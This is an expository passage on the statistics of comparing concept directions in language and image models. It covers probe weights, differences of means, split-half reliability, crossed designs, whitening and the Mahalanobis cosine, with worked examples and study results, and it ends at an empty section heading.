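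### How 1,036 concept directions converge

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, October 2026), the largest test of these ideas, estimated directions for 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty versus deception, in models with 8 to 9 billion parameters from three families. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of every contrast, in five languages and ten genres. The stories came in matched pairs with the same characters and situation. The direction for each contrast is the difference of means.

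The table gives the range of the median across three models. The last column applies the Spearman–Brown formula to the agreement at 8 stories.

| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Agreement of two estimates | Agreement predicted from 8 stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 | – |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | – | 0.994–0.995 | 0.98 |

With 8 stories per side, the directions already classify well but are far from reproducible. If two estimates of the same direction have a cosine of 0.43 with each other, each has a cosine of √0.43, or 0.66, with the ideal direction that unlimited data would give. The gap between the classes along each estimate is then 66% of the gap along the ideal direction. If the scores vary equally within the classes along both directions, an AUROC of 0.98 for the ideal direction falls only to 0.91 for the noisy one, so a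 good AUROC is weak evidence that a direction is precise enough to compare with another.

The prediction for 128 stories is accurate. For 500, the observed agreement is higher than predicted, probably because the researchers kept matched stories together in the 500-story splits but sampled the two sides separately in the smaller ones. Matching cancels variation in characters and plot, and appears, from these figures, to have removed about three quarters of the noise. When the researchers compared quarters of the data, also keeping matched stories together, the agreement was 0.988 to 0.990. From this, the formula predicts 0.994 to 0.995 for halves, which is exactly what they observed.

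Scherbakov and colleagues also tested whether similar directions were merely repeated estimates of one direction. In Qwen3-8B, the contrast between warmth and coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the contrast between empathy and indifference. The test compares the distance from each direction to its nearest neighbor with the distance that noise alone would produce. It has three steps:

- Split the stories for each contrast in half, measure the agreement between the halves and correct it to the full sample.
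- Compute the cosine with the nearest other contrast across halves, so that shared noise cannot raise it.
- Convert both cosines to sines, which are near 0 for nearly parallel vectors, and divide the second by the first.

The ratio exceeded 2.4 for every contrast in all three models. For warmth and empathy, a cosine of 0.943 corresponds to a sine of 0.33, and the median full-sample agreement of about 0.997 corresponds to a sine of 0.07, so the ratio would be between 4 and 5. If the estimates are this precise, even a cosine of 0.943 doesn't show that two directions are the same.

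Random vectors are a poor reference for such a collection. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the 1,036 directions have an effective dimension of 10.3, which implies a typical cosine of about 0.31, 20 times the value for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 between two of these directions is therefore ordinary for the collection, though far above chance. The largest shared component roughly separates good from bad, such as earning trust from breaking it.

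### Split halves with less data

Most researchers have far fewer texts. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, estimated sentiment directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba from pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed. They used three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama, a model for African languages. For each language, they chose a layer using 10 topics and measured split-half agreement on 15 others, with 60 pairs in total. They kept all messages on a topic in the same half, because a topic shared between the halves could make them agree.

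At the last token, agreement between the two halves was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Probes at the same layers predicted sentiment better than chance in all three languages. In the smallest Gemma model, the Yoruba probe was right 62.5% of the time, although agreement was only 0.10.

Noise can make identical directions look unrelated. In the same model, the sentiment directions from original Yoruba messages and from human translations into Yoruba had a cosine of 0.058. Split-half agreement was only 0.101 for the originals and 0.019 for the translations. After the Spearman–Brown step, the attenuation formula gives an expected cosine of just 0.082 even if the true directions are identical, so the data are too noisy to distinguish identical directions from perpendicular ones.

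Probe weights were less reproducible than mean differences in all 23 comparisons by Said and colleagues. In the smallest Gemma model, the agreement for English was 0.516 for weights and 0.858 for mean differences. The comparison somewhat favors mean differences, because the researchers chose the layers where mean differences agreed best. But probe weights were also less stable across folds in Mehrafarin and Konstas's data. Researchers should therefore measure r for the type of vector they intend to compare.

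The cosine between two fitted directions can exceed the value expected for identical directions if their samples share noise. Said and colleagues also translated the original messages into English and back. In all 15 comparisons, the directions from the original and back-translated messages had a higher cosine than the formula gives for identical directions, such as 0.889 against 0.814. The back-translations derive from the same sentences, so both directions contain much of the same noise. A cosine above the expected value is therefore a sign that the two samples are not independent.

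In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) plotted a cosine against a floor and a ceiling. They gave models the medical data of 768 patients and a sentence on how much worse a missed case of diabetes is than a false alarm, or the reverse. The cosine was between two directions of change in the activations. One was the change when a missed case went from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the other was the change when a false alarm went from 2 to 20 times as bad as a missed case. These changes should push a decision in opposite ways, so a model that fully combined the number with the type of error would have a cosine near −1.

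In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine stayed close to the split-half agreement through the first 30 layers, then fell to about 0.8. The early layers therefore seem to represent a larger number in much the same way whichever error it describes. This interpretation depends on using the split-half agreement as a ceiling, since comparing the cosine with the floor of 1/√d would show only that the directions are related. Liu and colleagues describe no correction from half to full samples, so the ceiling is slightly too low. They also estimated both directions from the same patients, so shared noise may have raised the cosine.

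### What the correction leaves in place

Split-half agreement measures how much a direction would change with another sample of the same kind of text. It does not detect an error that shifts the direction the same way in both halves. When Said and colleagues averaged over tokens, the Yoruba sentiment direction from one AfroLlama layer had a split-half agreement of 0.943. But its cosine with a sentence-length direction was 0.997, so it was almost entirely a length direction.

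The two probes for Anna's belief, which cancel different distractors, have the same problem. With unlimited data, r would be 1 for both, and the corrected cosine would still be −0.6. The correction would also leave the cosine of 0.98 between the truth and belief probes unchanged.

Scherbakov and colleagues measured such a tilt for differences of means by comparing the direction from one group of stories with the direction for the same contrast from all the other stories. The last column gives the cosine expected from sampling noise alone, estimated from the agreement between quarters of the data.

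| How the two sets of stories differ | Observed cosine | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random halves | 0.994–0.995 | 0.994 |
| Language | 0.947–0.959 | 0.99 |
| Genre | 0.914–0.920 | 0.985 |
| Model that wrote the stories | 0.865–0.873 | 0.994 |

In the last row, each direction still classified the other model's stories with a median AUROC of at least 0.993. More stories from the same two models would not raise the cosine. For a typical contrast, the directions fitted to the two models' stories have a cosine of 0.87, which is lower than the 0.943 between warmth and empathy, and they would easily pass the separability test. The test can therefore rule out sampling noise as the reason two directions differ, but a difference in how the stories were written could produce the same result.

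A researcher can include part of this tilt in the ceiling by splitting the data along the relevant difference. For example, a researcher comparing warmth with empathy could estimate warmth from stories written by one model and empathy from stories written by the other, then compare the cosine between them with the cosine between the two models' warmth estimates. This accounts only for differences within the dataset, so if all the stories have the same writer, the writer's effect can't be measured.

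## Does comparing differences of class means solve the problem?

In the examples about Anna, comparing differences of means would have avoided both errors. The two probes for her belief had a cosine of −0.6, but the difference of means δ is the same in both sets of stories, so the cosine between the two differences is 1. The truth and belief probes had a cosine of 0.98, but the differences of means for truth and belief are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.

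Computing δ takes two averages and a subtraction. It doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix, so directions along which activations barely vary can't dominate the result, and it has no regularization penalty that two researchers might set differently. δ also estimates how activations change on average when the label changes, which is closer to what the comparison is about. Distractors add noise to this estimate, and although they average out in a large sample if they are unrelated to the label, they are often related to it.

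### Pattern-based concept vectors

Researchers who study image networks usually take the weights of a linear classifier as a concept's direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose using the activation pattern instead and estimating it without a probe. A probe predicts the label t from all the numbers in an activation x at once. They reverse the regression and predict each number from the label:

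h = cov(x, t) / Var(t)

If t is 1 for a share p of the examples and 0 for the rest, the covariance is p(1 − p)δ and the variance is p(1 − p), so h equals δ. In the tense data, the first number's covariance with the label is 0.5 and the label's variance is 0.25, so their ratio is 2, the same as the difference of means. The regression form is more general than subtracting two means because it also works with graded labels, such as a number of pedestrians, and with several labels at once.

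Pahde and colleagues prove that noise unrelated to the label does not change the expected pattern. They also show that multiplying the same coordinate of every activation vector by 10 makes its entry in the pattern ten times larger, whereas its weight in an unpenalized logistic regression becomes ten times smaller. The pattern therefore scales with the data, but the cosine similarity between two patterns still depends on the units of each coordinate, as it does for two weight vectors.

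To test patterns against a known answer, the researchers added concepts to images: a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, and body parts on computer-generated birds. They measured the true change in activation by running images through the network with and without the concept. At all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, and on all three datasets, patterns had a higher average cosine with this change than classifier weights did. The weights separated the classes better. This test somewhat favors patterns, because it defines the true direction as a change in activations, which is what a pattern estimates.

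A second experiment doesn't have this problem. The networks had learned to treat the timestamp as a sign of melanoma, and Pahde and colleagues retrained them with a penalty on sensitivity along the estimated direction. They measured how much of VGG16's decision came from the part of the image with the timestamp. This share was 62% before retraining, 26% after retraining with the pattern, and 54%–60% after retraining with the weights of four kinds of linear classifier. The share from real band-aids in the photographs fell from 51% to 31% with the pattern and to 43%–50% with the weights.

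In two other networks, patterns improved this measure by at most 3 percentage points over weights. Patterns still gave higher accuracy when every test image had a timestamp, with 73% against 54% to 60% in one network and 61% against 54% or 55% in the other. δ is least accurate for concepts that occur together, which Pahde and colleagues leave to future work.

### Correlated labels

Suppose that the truth of a claim shifts the activations by a vector a, and that Anna's belief in it shifts them by a vector b. The two vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Each label is positive for half of the claims, and the labels have a correlation of ρ. Anna then believes a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the true claims and (1 − ρ)/2 of the false ones, a gap of ρ. The difference of means for truth picks up this gap along with the effect of truth itself, and the same happens in reverse for belief:

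δ_truth = a + ρb

δ_belief = ρa + b

If a and b have length 1, the dot product of these vectors is 2ρ and each has a squared length of 1 + ρ². So

cosine = 2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

| Claims on which truth and belief agree | Correlation ρ | Cosine of the mean differences |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.5 | −0.80 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.98 |

Even a weak correlation, with agreement on 60% of claims, gives a cosine of 0.38. That is higher than the 0.26 that Reblitz-Richardson took as a sign that the moral categories are separate but related. Collecting more stories of the same kind does not help, because the error is the same in every sample. Split-half agreement would approach 1 while the cosine stayed at 0.38.

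The formula also shows why we can't tell from ordinary stories whether a model tracks Anna's belief at all. If the model represents only the facts, b is zero and δ_belief is ρa, which is parallel to δ_truth. With 90% agreement, the cosine would be 1.00 for a model with no representation of belief and 0.98 for a model that represents belief separately and as strongly as truth.

Fitted weights can distinguish the two concepts better than the mean differences δ here, because a probe can cancel the part of its score that comes from the other concept. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the activations contain noise with a standard deviation of 16% of the length of a in every direction. The discriminant weights for truth and belief then have a cosine of 0.34, compared with 0.98 for the mean differences. If the noise is about three times as large, the cosine between the weights rises to 0.87.

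### A shared comparison class

A similar problem arises when researchers contrast each of two concepts with the same neutral texts. Suppose one set of stories is about what Anna believes, another is about what her brother believes, and a third is about the weather. If we subtract the weather mean from each of the other two means, both differences share that subtracted vector.

If the three class means are perpendicular and equally long, the dot product of the two differences is the squared length of the weather mean. The squared length of each difference is twice that, so the cosine is 0.5. Geometrically, the three means are the corners of an equilateral triangle, whose angles are 60 degrees. A cosine of 0.5 would be no evidence that the model represents Anna's and her brother's beliefs in a shared way. If the weather stories were more unusual and their mean was twice as long as the others,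 the same calculation would give 0.8.

This probably explains the average cosine of 0.53 between Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral probes when they shared one pool of neutral sentences. The formula applies only loosely because those were fitted weights, but the value is close to 0.5.

The baseline can also be negative. If a researcher contrasts each of K unrelated categories with all the others, the expected cosine between two of the differences is −1/(K − 1), or −0.2 for six categories.

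Drawing two separate samples from the same neutral pool solves only part of the problem. It removes the sampling noise that the two differences would otherwise share, but both samples still have the same expected mean. Each concept needs its own comparison texts, which differ from the positive texts only in that concept. For Anna's belief, these could be stories with the same characters and events, but in which she believes something else.

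### Crossed designs

The best remedy for correlated labels is a crossed design, with equal numbers of every combination of truth and belief. Then ρ is 0, and each difference of means contains only its own concept. Four stories about Anna's keys are enough if we test two claims on each:

| What happens | "The keys are in the drawer" | "The keys are in the coat pocket" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves the keys from the drawer | True, believed | False, not believed |
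| Her brother moves them to the pocket after she leaves | False, believed | True, not believed |
| She watches him move them to the pocket | False, not believed | True, believed |
| She watches him move them, leaves, and he puts them back | True, not believed | False, believed |

The second claim prevents a less obvious correlation, between belief and the number of events in a story. With the drawer claim alone, the brother moves the keys an average of 0.5 times in stories where Anna believes the claim and 1.5 times in stories where she doesn't, so the difference of means for belief would partly reflect the number of events. With both claims, every story appears once on each side of the belief contrast, and the difference in event counts cancels.

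Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show how a small crossed dataset can help separate two concepts. They built a training set of 2,066 images in which every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land. The bird and background labels are identical in this set, so their differences of class means would be too. To isolate the background, they placed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaged the change in activation within each pair, which cancels the bird. They then trained an image network on the original set with a penalty for using this background direction. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty.

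Some combinations don't exist or have no labels. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) looked for the sex and age of gorillas in the activations of an image network. Young gorillas lack reliable visible signs of sex, so the dataset has sex labels only for adults. About 71% of the adult images show females, so a difference of means between adults and young gorillas could include part of the difference between the sexes. Without sex labels for the young gorillas, it isn't possible to balance the sexes across the two age groups.

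### Regression on both labels

If the labels are correlated but not identical, we can separate their effects statistically. Instead of predicting each number in the activation from one label, we predict it from both:

x = c + t₁a + t₂b + ε

Here t₁ and t₂ are 1 or 0 for truth and belief, c is a constant and ε is noise. For balanced labels, the solution for a is

a = (δ_truth − ρ δ_belief) / (1 − ρ²)

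and the solution for b swaps the two differences. In the example where truth shifts the activations by (3, 0) and belief by (0, 3), labels that agree 90% of the time give mean differences of (3, 2.4) and (2.4, 3). Their cosine is 0.98. The regression subtracts 0.8 times the second from the first to get (1.08, 0), then divides by 0.36, which recovers (3, 0).

If the model represented only the facts, the true shift for belief would be zero, and the regression's estimate would be a short vector of noise. The cosine between that estimate and the truth vector would be meaningless, so the estimate's length relative to its sampling error would be more informative than its angle.

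Regression loses precision because only the claims on which the labels disagree can separate their effects. With ρ = 0.8, 1,000 claims give as precise an estimate as 360 claims in a crossed design. The errors in the two estimates are also correlated, since overestimating one effect tends to mean underestimating the other. Two regression vectors that contain only noise would have an expected cosine of −0.8, while two ordinary mean differences from the same data would have one of 0.8. Estimating the two vectors from separate halves of the stories avoids this correlation between errors.

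The equation also assumes that the effects of truth and belief are additive. If a false belief changes the activations by more or less than the sum of those effects, the estimates depend on how common each combination of truth and belief is. With a crossed design, we can check the assumption by measuring the shift for truth separately among claims Anna believes and claims she doesn't.

### One behavior, several mean differences

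Even with correct and balanced labels, δ depends on how the researcher presents the task. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used Llama 2 7B to compute mean differences for 36 datasets about an AI assistant's behavior and personality, and compared seven kinds of prompt for the same behaviors. Some already contained the answer, while others gave an instruction, five examples, or both.

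The cosines between vectors for the same behavior ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on the pair of prompt types. When neither prompt contained the answer, they were 0.32 to 0.44. Sampling noise explains little of this, because for prompts with instructions, even vectors computed from small subsets of the data had cosines above 0.9 with the full-data vector. One likely reason for the lowest values is that a model about to write an answer computes something different from a model that has just read one.

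All seven kinds of vector steered the model about equally well on average, and they tended to work on the same datasets. None was reliable, since steering moved the model away from the intended behavior on about a third of test questions. Many of these pairs would count as near-orthogonal by Azizian and colleagues' cutoff of 0.5, although the researcher intended both vectors in each pair to capture the same behavior. A researcher comparing Anna's belief with the truth should therefore use the same prompt format and token for both.

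### Worse detection, better steering

The difference of means is often a weaker detector than a probe, as it was in all three of Sadeghi and Becker's models. Braun also found datasets where the classes overlapped along δ but separated completely along the weights of a fitted classifier. Braun's result is weaker than it looks, because each classifier was fitted to the same 1,000 activations, and a linear rule can separate that few points in 4,096 dimensions however they are labeled.

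Directions near δ work better for changing a model's behavior. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with the family w_λ, which runs from a discriminant probe at small λ to δ at large λ. They added each direction to the activations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For truthfulness, they measured how much the log-probability of the true answer rose relative to that of the best false answer. For sentiment, they measured how much positive words gained over negative ones after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

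A harder push usually has a larger effect, but it also disrupts the model more. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers measured how much each push changed the model's next-word probabilities on 200 unrelated sentences, then compared all directions at push strengths that produced the same average change. This equalizes the disruption only on unrelated text, so some directions could still disrupt the task itself more than others.

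Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, well above the values near τ that suit probing. The researchers then repeated the test at ten layers in each model with a coarser set of λ values, treating all directions within one standard error of the best as equally good. The best range for steering lay closer to δ than the best range for probing did in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and in 55 of these the ranges did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness at an early Llama layer, where δ had almost no effect on the answers.

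A simple calculation explains much of this if we assume that only the part of a push along δ changes the behavior. At the probe end of the family, the directions have a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with δ, and the limit on side effects allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which is not enough to compensate. Sadeghi and Becker predicted the whole steering curve this way and correctly located the best range in all six combinations of model and concept at the main layer.

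The results support steering with a direction close to δ, but they don't show that δ itself is best. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than δ. However, the probes used long excerpts from reviews, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When both used the same texts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, no intermediate direction was clearly better than δ in the main test, which added the direction to the activations. When the activations were instead rotated toward the direction, an intermediate direction was better than δ in Llama and Qwen.

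### Predictivity and variance

Fel and colleagues describe the difference between probes and mean differences with one equation. For a direction v of length 1, let G be the gap between the class means along v, V the total variance of the activations along v, and R² the squared correlation between the scores and the label. With classes of equal size,

G² = 4 × R² × V

The discriminant maximizes R², which measures how well the scores predict the label. The difference of means maximizes G², so it gives equal importance to prediction and variance. Haufe and colleagues' two-dimensional example shows the trade-off:

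| Direction | R² | Variance V | Gap G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights, (1, 2) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.34 |
| Difference of means, (3, 0) | 0.69 | 3.27 | 3 |

Fel and colleagues then vary the importance of variance by maximizing R² × V^γ. This gives the discriminant when γ is 0, δ when γ is 1, and the direction of greatest variance, whatever the label, when γ is very large. A short calculation shows that the directions for γ between 0 and 1 are the same as those in Sadeghi and Becker's family, with λ = γV/(1 − γ). Values of γ above 1 give directions beyond δ, which that family does not include.

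In the experiment with birds and backgrounds, Fel and colleagues penalized a classifier's use of directions from across this range, keeping the rest of the network fixed. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was only about 61% to 63% with γ = 0. It rose quickly as γ increased, stayed roughly level between 1 and 2, and then fell. A nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 points better near γ = 1.5 than with δ. Their explanation is that a classifier relies mostly on directions where the activations vary a lot, so penalizing a direction where they vary little doesn't affect its main source of information.

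This could also explain the steering results, if later layers respond more strongly to directions along which the data normally vary. The equation alone doesn't show that they do, because it describes the data and not how later layers use them.

The argument for δ is firmer when the goal is to remove a concept. Fel and colleagues show that removing a single direction eliminates all linearly readable information about a concept only if the change to the activations is along δ. In the two-dimensional example, removing the probe's direction still let a second probe classify with an error rate of about 10%. Removing δ leaves only x₂, which has the same average in both classes, so a linear probe can do no better than chance.

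However, δ gives more weight to directions with high variance, which can be a problem when comparing concepts. Suppose the activations have a variance of 400 along one direction, perhaps because texts differ in length, and the labels for truth and belief each have an R² of only 0.01 with it. The equation gives a gap of 4 between the class means along that direction. Suppose each concept also has its own direction, with a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.8, which gives a gap of 1.8. These two directions are perpendicular and predict the labels far better, but the shared direction dominates both mean differences, so the cosine between the mean differences is 0.83. Sadeghi and Becker found a component of this kind in Gemma, where a large part of δ helped neither to detect the concept nor to steer the model.

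## Does whitening solve the problem?

Whitening changes the coordinates so that activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction. Computing the cosine in these coordinates is a compromise between comparing probe weights, where directions with very little variance can dominate, and comparing mean differences, where directions with a lot of variance can dominate. The result no longer depends on the units, and whitening corrects much of the false separation in the examples about Anna. However, it does not correct false identity, and it makes the cosine depend on which texts the researcher uses to measure the variance.

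### What whitening does to activations and to weights

*Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) defines whitening as multiplying each activation x by a matrix W so that every coordinate has a variance of 1 and every pair of coordinates has a covariance of 0. Standardizing also gives each coordinate a variance of 1, but it leaves the correlations in place.

In the tense data, the total covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). One way to whiten the data is to replace each activation (x₁, x₂) with (x₁ − x₂, x₂). The past-tense sentences become (2, 1) and (2, 3), and the present-tense ones become (0, 1) and (0, 3). The two coordinates are now uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1.

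When whitening changes the activations, a probe's weights have to change in the opposite way to keep its scores the same. The original weights, (1, −1), subtract the second number from the first. The whitened activations already contain this difference as their first number, so the equivalent weights are (1, 0). In general, if we multiply the activations by W, we have to multiply the weights by the inverse of Wᵀ. Whitening shrinks activations along directions of high variance, so it stretches weights along those directions.

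The difference of means δ transforms like the activations because it is a difference between two points. In the tense data, whitening leaves it at (2, 0). The weights were 45 degrees away from it before whitening and are now parallel to it. Whitening makes the weights (the filter) and the mean difference (the pattern) parallel for every linear discriminant. If W is Σ^(−1/2), the mean difference becomes Σ^(−1/2)δ, and the weights, Σ⁻¹δ, become Σ^(1/2)Σ⁻¹δ, which is the same vector.

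Kessy and colleagues show that infinitely many matrices W whiten the same data. Each satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the data's covariance matrix, and any two differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Rotations and reflections don't change cosines, so the choice of whitening matrix doesn't affect the cosine similarity between probes.

It does matter to anyone who reads the weights one number at a time. We could also whiten the tense data by keeping x₁ and adjusting x₂. The equivalent weights would then be (0.71, −0.71), which emphasize both numbers equally. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such preprocessing stops a classifier from relying on distractors. Clark and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two simple shapes apart on a noisy background, applied five preprocessing methods, and checked whether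 16 explanation techniques picked out the pixels of the shapes. With three of the methods, the explanations were nearly as accurate as they were with uncorrelated noise. But in a two-number problem like Haufe and colleagues' example, four of the five methods left some weight on the second number, which originally carried no information about the class. Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection. If the data contain more sources of variation than numbers, whitening has to mix informative and uninformative sources in the new coordinates.

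### Three cosines from one formula

Suppose that two concepts, A and B, have mean differences δ_A and δ_B and the same within-class covariance Σ_W. The comparison of mean differences, the comparison of weights and the whitened comparison are then all cases of one formula:

cosine = δ_AᵀΣ_W⁻ᵏδ_B / √(δ_AᵀΣ_W⁻ᵏδ_A × δ_BᵀΣ_W⁻ᵏδ_B)

The cosine between two concepts can be computed with an inner product of the form δ_AᵀΣ_W⁻ᵏδ_B, where δ_A and δ_B are the concepts' mean differences and Σ_W is the covariance. With k = 0, the covariance drops out, which leaves the cosine of the mean differences. With k = 1, the result is the cosine after whitening. With k = 2, it is the cosine of the discriminant weights Σ_W⁻¹δ_A and Σ_W⁻¹δ_B, whose dot product is δ_AᵀΣ_W⁻²δ_B.

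For truth and belief in the two-dimensional example, where δ is (3, 0) for one and (0, 3) for the other, the three cosines are very different:

| k | Vectors | Cosine of truth and belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Differences of means | 0 |
| 1 | Either kind of vector, after whitening | 0.77 |
| 2 | Discriminant weights | 0.98 |

The inverse of Σ_W is proportional to the matrix with rows (0.15, 0.30) and (0.30, 1.02), so the middle value is 0.30/√(0.15 × 1.02). Each increase in k divides the contribution of each principal axis by its variance, which is 1.11 for one axis and 0.06 for the other. Relative to the other axis, the low-variance axis has 20 times as much influence under whitening as it does at k = 0, and almost 400 times as much under the discriminant weights.

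The weights are easy to transform in the wrong direction. Multiplying them by Σ_W^(−1/2), as if they were activations, gives the case k = 3, with a cosine of 0.999, and makes the original distortion worse.

### The Mahalanobis cosine

For two fitted probes, we can compute the whitened cosine without changing coordinates:

Mahalanobis cosine = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here Σ is the total covariance of a chosen set of activations. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on those activations, and the terms under the root are the scores' variances. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the scores.

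If Σ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine is therefore the correlation between two probes' scores on hypothetical data in which activations vary equally in every direction. No language model produces activations like that, so the ordinary cosine is weak evidence of whether two probes agree on real text.

The Mahalanobis cosine depends only on scores, so rescaling the activations does not change it if the weights change to match. Weights along directions in which the data do not vary have no effect on it either. When the third number in the tense data copied the second, the weights (1, −1, 0) and (1, 9, −10) had an ordinary cosine of −0.42. Both give identical scores for each sentence, so their Mahalanobis cosine is 1.

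The Mahalanobis cosine also improves the comparison of the two probes for Anna's belief, whose weights are (1, 2) and (1, −2). On the second researcher's stories, the total covariance has the rows (3.27, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.15). The covariance between the probes' scores is 2.67, and their variances are 5.07 and 2.67. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore 2.67/√(5.07 × 2.67), or 0.73, while the ordinary cosine is −0.6. The first researcher's probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on these stories, so 0.73 reflects how the probes behave much better than −0.6 does. The value is below 1 because the first researcher's probe also responds to formality, which the second probe cancels.

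| Probes | Activations used for Σ | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, two sets of stories | Second set of stories | −0.6 | 0.73 |
| Truth and belief, each fitted without varying the other | Belief data | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Truth and belief, both fitted on a crossed design | Crossed design | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The second row shows that whitening does not correct false identity. The value of 0.99 accurately reflects how similar these two probes are, since the truth probe also responds to Anna's belief, but refitting both probes on a crossed design lowers it to 0.11.

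### How well it predicts transfer

Two probes that give similar scores on a dataset should classify it about equally well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests this on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers fitted a probe on each of their datasets of true and false statements and of honest and dishonest answers, then measured its AUROC on each of the others. They also compared each probe with a reference probe fitted on the target dataset, using both the ordinary cosine and the Mahalanobis cosine, which takes into account the covariance of the target data. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

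The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs, whether or not the probes transferred. A probe for statements that are true by definition had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, while a probe for sycophantic lies had an AUROC of only 0.60 on definitions. The researchers attribute the ordinary cosine's failure to track transfer to the uneven variance of the activations, which have 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimension below 200. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the ordinary one.

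They also argue that the cosine is a poor measure of similarity, and that this is why it predicted transfer only moderately in Azizian and colleagues' study. This explanation is plausible, and it weakens the case that near-orthogonal weights show separate representations of truth. However, a flaw in the cosine does not explain the poor transfer, which Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

In a follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) extended the test to more models and concepts. They used 24 datasets: ten on truthfulness, six on the gender of a writer or of a person in a text, and eight on standard language tasks such as classifying sentiment or topic. They used one half of each target dataset to obtain the reference probe and the covariance, and the other half to compute the AUROC.

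| Model and datasets | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, gender | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Three other layers of the largest model gave similar results. On the language tasks, where many pairs of datasets are largely unrelated, the ordinary cosine barely predicted transfer.

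### Why the relationship is nearly a straight line

Ying and colleagues also prove why the fit is so close. They consider a target dataset with two classes of equal size and a probe with weights w from another dataset. They define s as the gap between the probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within a class. The discriminant weights for the target data, Σ_W⁻¹δ, give the largest possible value of s, called z.

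We can rescale w so that its scores have a within-class variance of 1, which makes w·δ equal to s. The total covariance is Σ_W plus a quarter of δδᵀ, so the three terms in the Mahalanobis cosine are

- covariance of the two probes' scores: s(1 + z²/4)
- variance of the transferred probe's scores: 1 + s²/4
- variance of the reference probe's scores: z²(1 + z²/4)

Putting these together gives the theorem:

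Mahalanobis cosine = (s/z) × √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

For Anna's belief, s is 1.79 and z is 4.63, which again gives 0.73. When z is very large, the formula simplifies to s/√(4 + s²).

If the scores within each class are normally distributed, the AUROC also depends only on s. It equals Φ(s/√2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Both functions rise steeply at first and then level off, so a plot of one against the other is nearly a straight line, with a slope of 1/√π, or 0.564, at its center.

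| s | Mahalanobis cosine, for large z | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The theory implies four conditions under which the relationship should weaken, and Ying and colleagues confirmed each of them, the first two on real activations and the others on artificial data:

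- **Within-class covariance.** With Σ_W in place of the total covariance, the Mahalanobis cosine is simply s/z. It no longer levels off as the AUROC does, and R² fell from 0.98 to 0.83. For Anna's belief, the value would be 0.39 instead of 0.73.
- **A difference of means as the reference.** The proof relies on the fact that Σ_W times the reference weights gives δ, which is true of discriminant weights but not generally of δ itself. R² fell to 0.79.
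- **Classes that are hard to separate.** When z is 2 or less, the slope of the line depends on z, so different datasets lie on different lines. R² fell to 0.67 for a mixture of such datasets.
- **Unequal classes.** The slope becomes steeper as one class becomes rarer. R² fell to 0.84 when the positive class made up between 0.4% and 50% of the examples.

The assumption of normal scores seems to matter less. The relationship stayed almost linear in simulations with clearly non-normal scores.

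### Why good prediction is almost guaranteed

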